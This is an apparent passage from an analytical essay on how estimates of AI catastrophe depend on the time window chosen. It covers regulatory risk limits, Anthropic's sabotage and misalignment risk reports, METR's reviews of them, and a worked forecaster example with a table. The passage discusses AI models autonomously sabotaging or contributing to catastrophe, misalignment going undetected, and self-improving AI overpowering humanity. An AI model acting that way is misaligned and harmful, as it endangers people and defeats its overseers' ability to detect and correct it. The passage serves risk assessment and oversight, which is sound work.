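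Regulators would learn very little from a clean record. A company with a 1% monthly risk of causing a catastrophe has an 89% chance of getting through a year without one, and a company with three times that risk has a 70% chance. Regulators must therefore rely on the assessors' judgment. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone can confidently limit the risk even over a few months, because AI systems that improve themselves might suddenly become able to topple states or overpower humanity.

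Converting the limit into an estimate of risk by 2070 would require knowing the actual hazard in every month until then, including any months after the rule ended and the hazard from developers outside the United States. Companies also get little credit under the limit for research that pays off later, and Lifland's group worries that the rule would reward keeping near-term risk low without adequately encouraging long-term alignment work.

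### The systems that exist now

Some claims use the shortest window, covering only the models that exist on a given date. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's summer 2025 models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's August 2026 assessment covers models as of July 15. A commentary on it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low".

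METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reviewed that part of the assessment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They found the evidence far from adequate to rule out misalignment confidently, and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

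For a later date, the reason for the low rating matters more than the rating itself. If the models were safe because their developers knew how to align them, that would be some evidence that the next models will be safe too, and it would lower the conditional risk. If they were safe because they weren't capable enough to do much harm, their safety is less reassuring with each more capable model. Wallace's 2% is also less reassuring for later dates, because it rested on doubt about whether advanced AI would arrive by the end date.

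Two other METR findings suggest that the models' limited capability may not be reassuring for long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

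Anthropic gives its rating in words, so suppose for illustration that "low" meant a hazard of 0.01% a month. If the hazard stayed constant, the risk would be 0.5% over four years and 5.2% by the end of 2070, almost exactly Carlsmith's estimate. If it started there but doubled every six months as models improved, the risk would reach 20% within four years.

A claim about present systems can also cover later ones if it specifies which ones. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its assessment also applied to future models within a specified scope. Readers can check whether a new model falls within such a scope, which they can't do if a report only states that risk is low.

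### One set of beliefs in every window

A hypothetical forecaster at the start of 2027 thinks no APS systems exist yet. She gives a 50% chance that they arrive in 2035, 30% in 2055, 10% in 2100 and 10% that nobody ever builds them. If they arrive, she gives a 20% chance that they eventually cause an existential catastrophe, regardless of the arrival date. She thinks such a catastrophe would be equally likely to come three or thirty years after arrival.

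Arrival in 2035 contributes 0.50 × 20%, or 10 percentage points, all of it by 2065. Arrival in 2055 contributes 6 points, half in 2058 and half in 2085. Her risk by 2070 is therefore 10 + 3, or 13%. The last column shows her answers after a policy delays every arrival by ten years without making any system safer.

| Window | Her estimate | After a ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar date: by 2070 | 13% | 8% |
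| Calendar date: by 2100 | 16% | 16% |
| Rolling: in the next 10 years | 0% | 0% |
| Rolling: in the next 100 years | 17% | 17% |
| Conditional: ever, given arrival by 2070 | 20% | 20% |
| Conditional: by 2070, given arrival by 2070 | 16% | 10% |
| From arrival: within 10 years, given arrival | 10% | 10% |
| From arrival: within 100 years, given arrival by 2070 | 20% | 20% |
| Open-ended: ever | 18% | 18% |
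| Monthly: average hazard in the 10 years after arrival | 0.09% a month | 0.09% a month |
| Present systems: from those that exist in 2027 | 0% | 0% |
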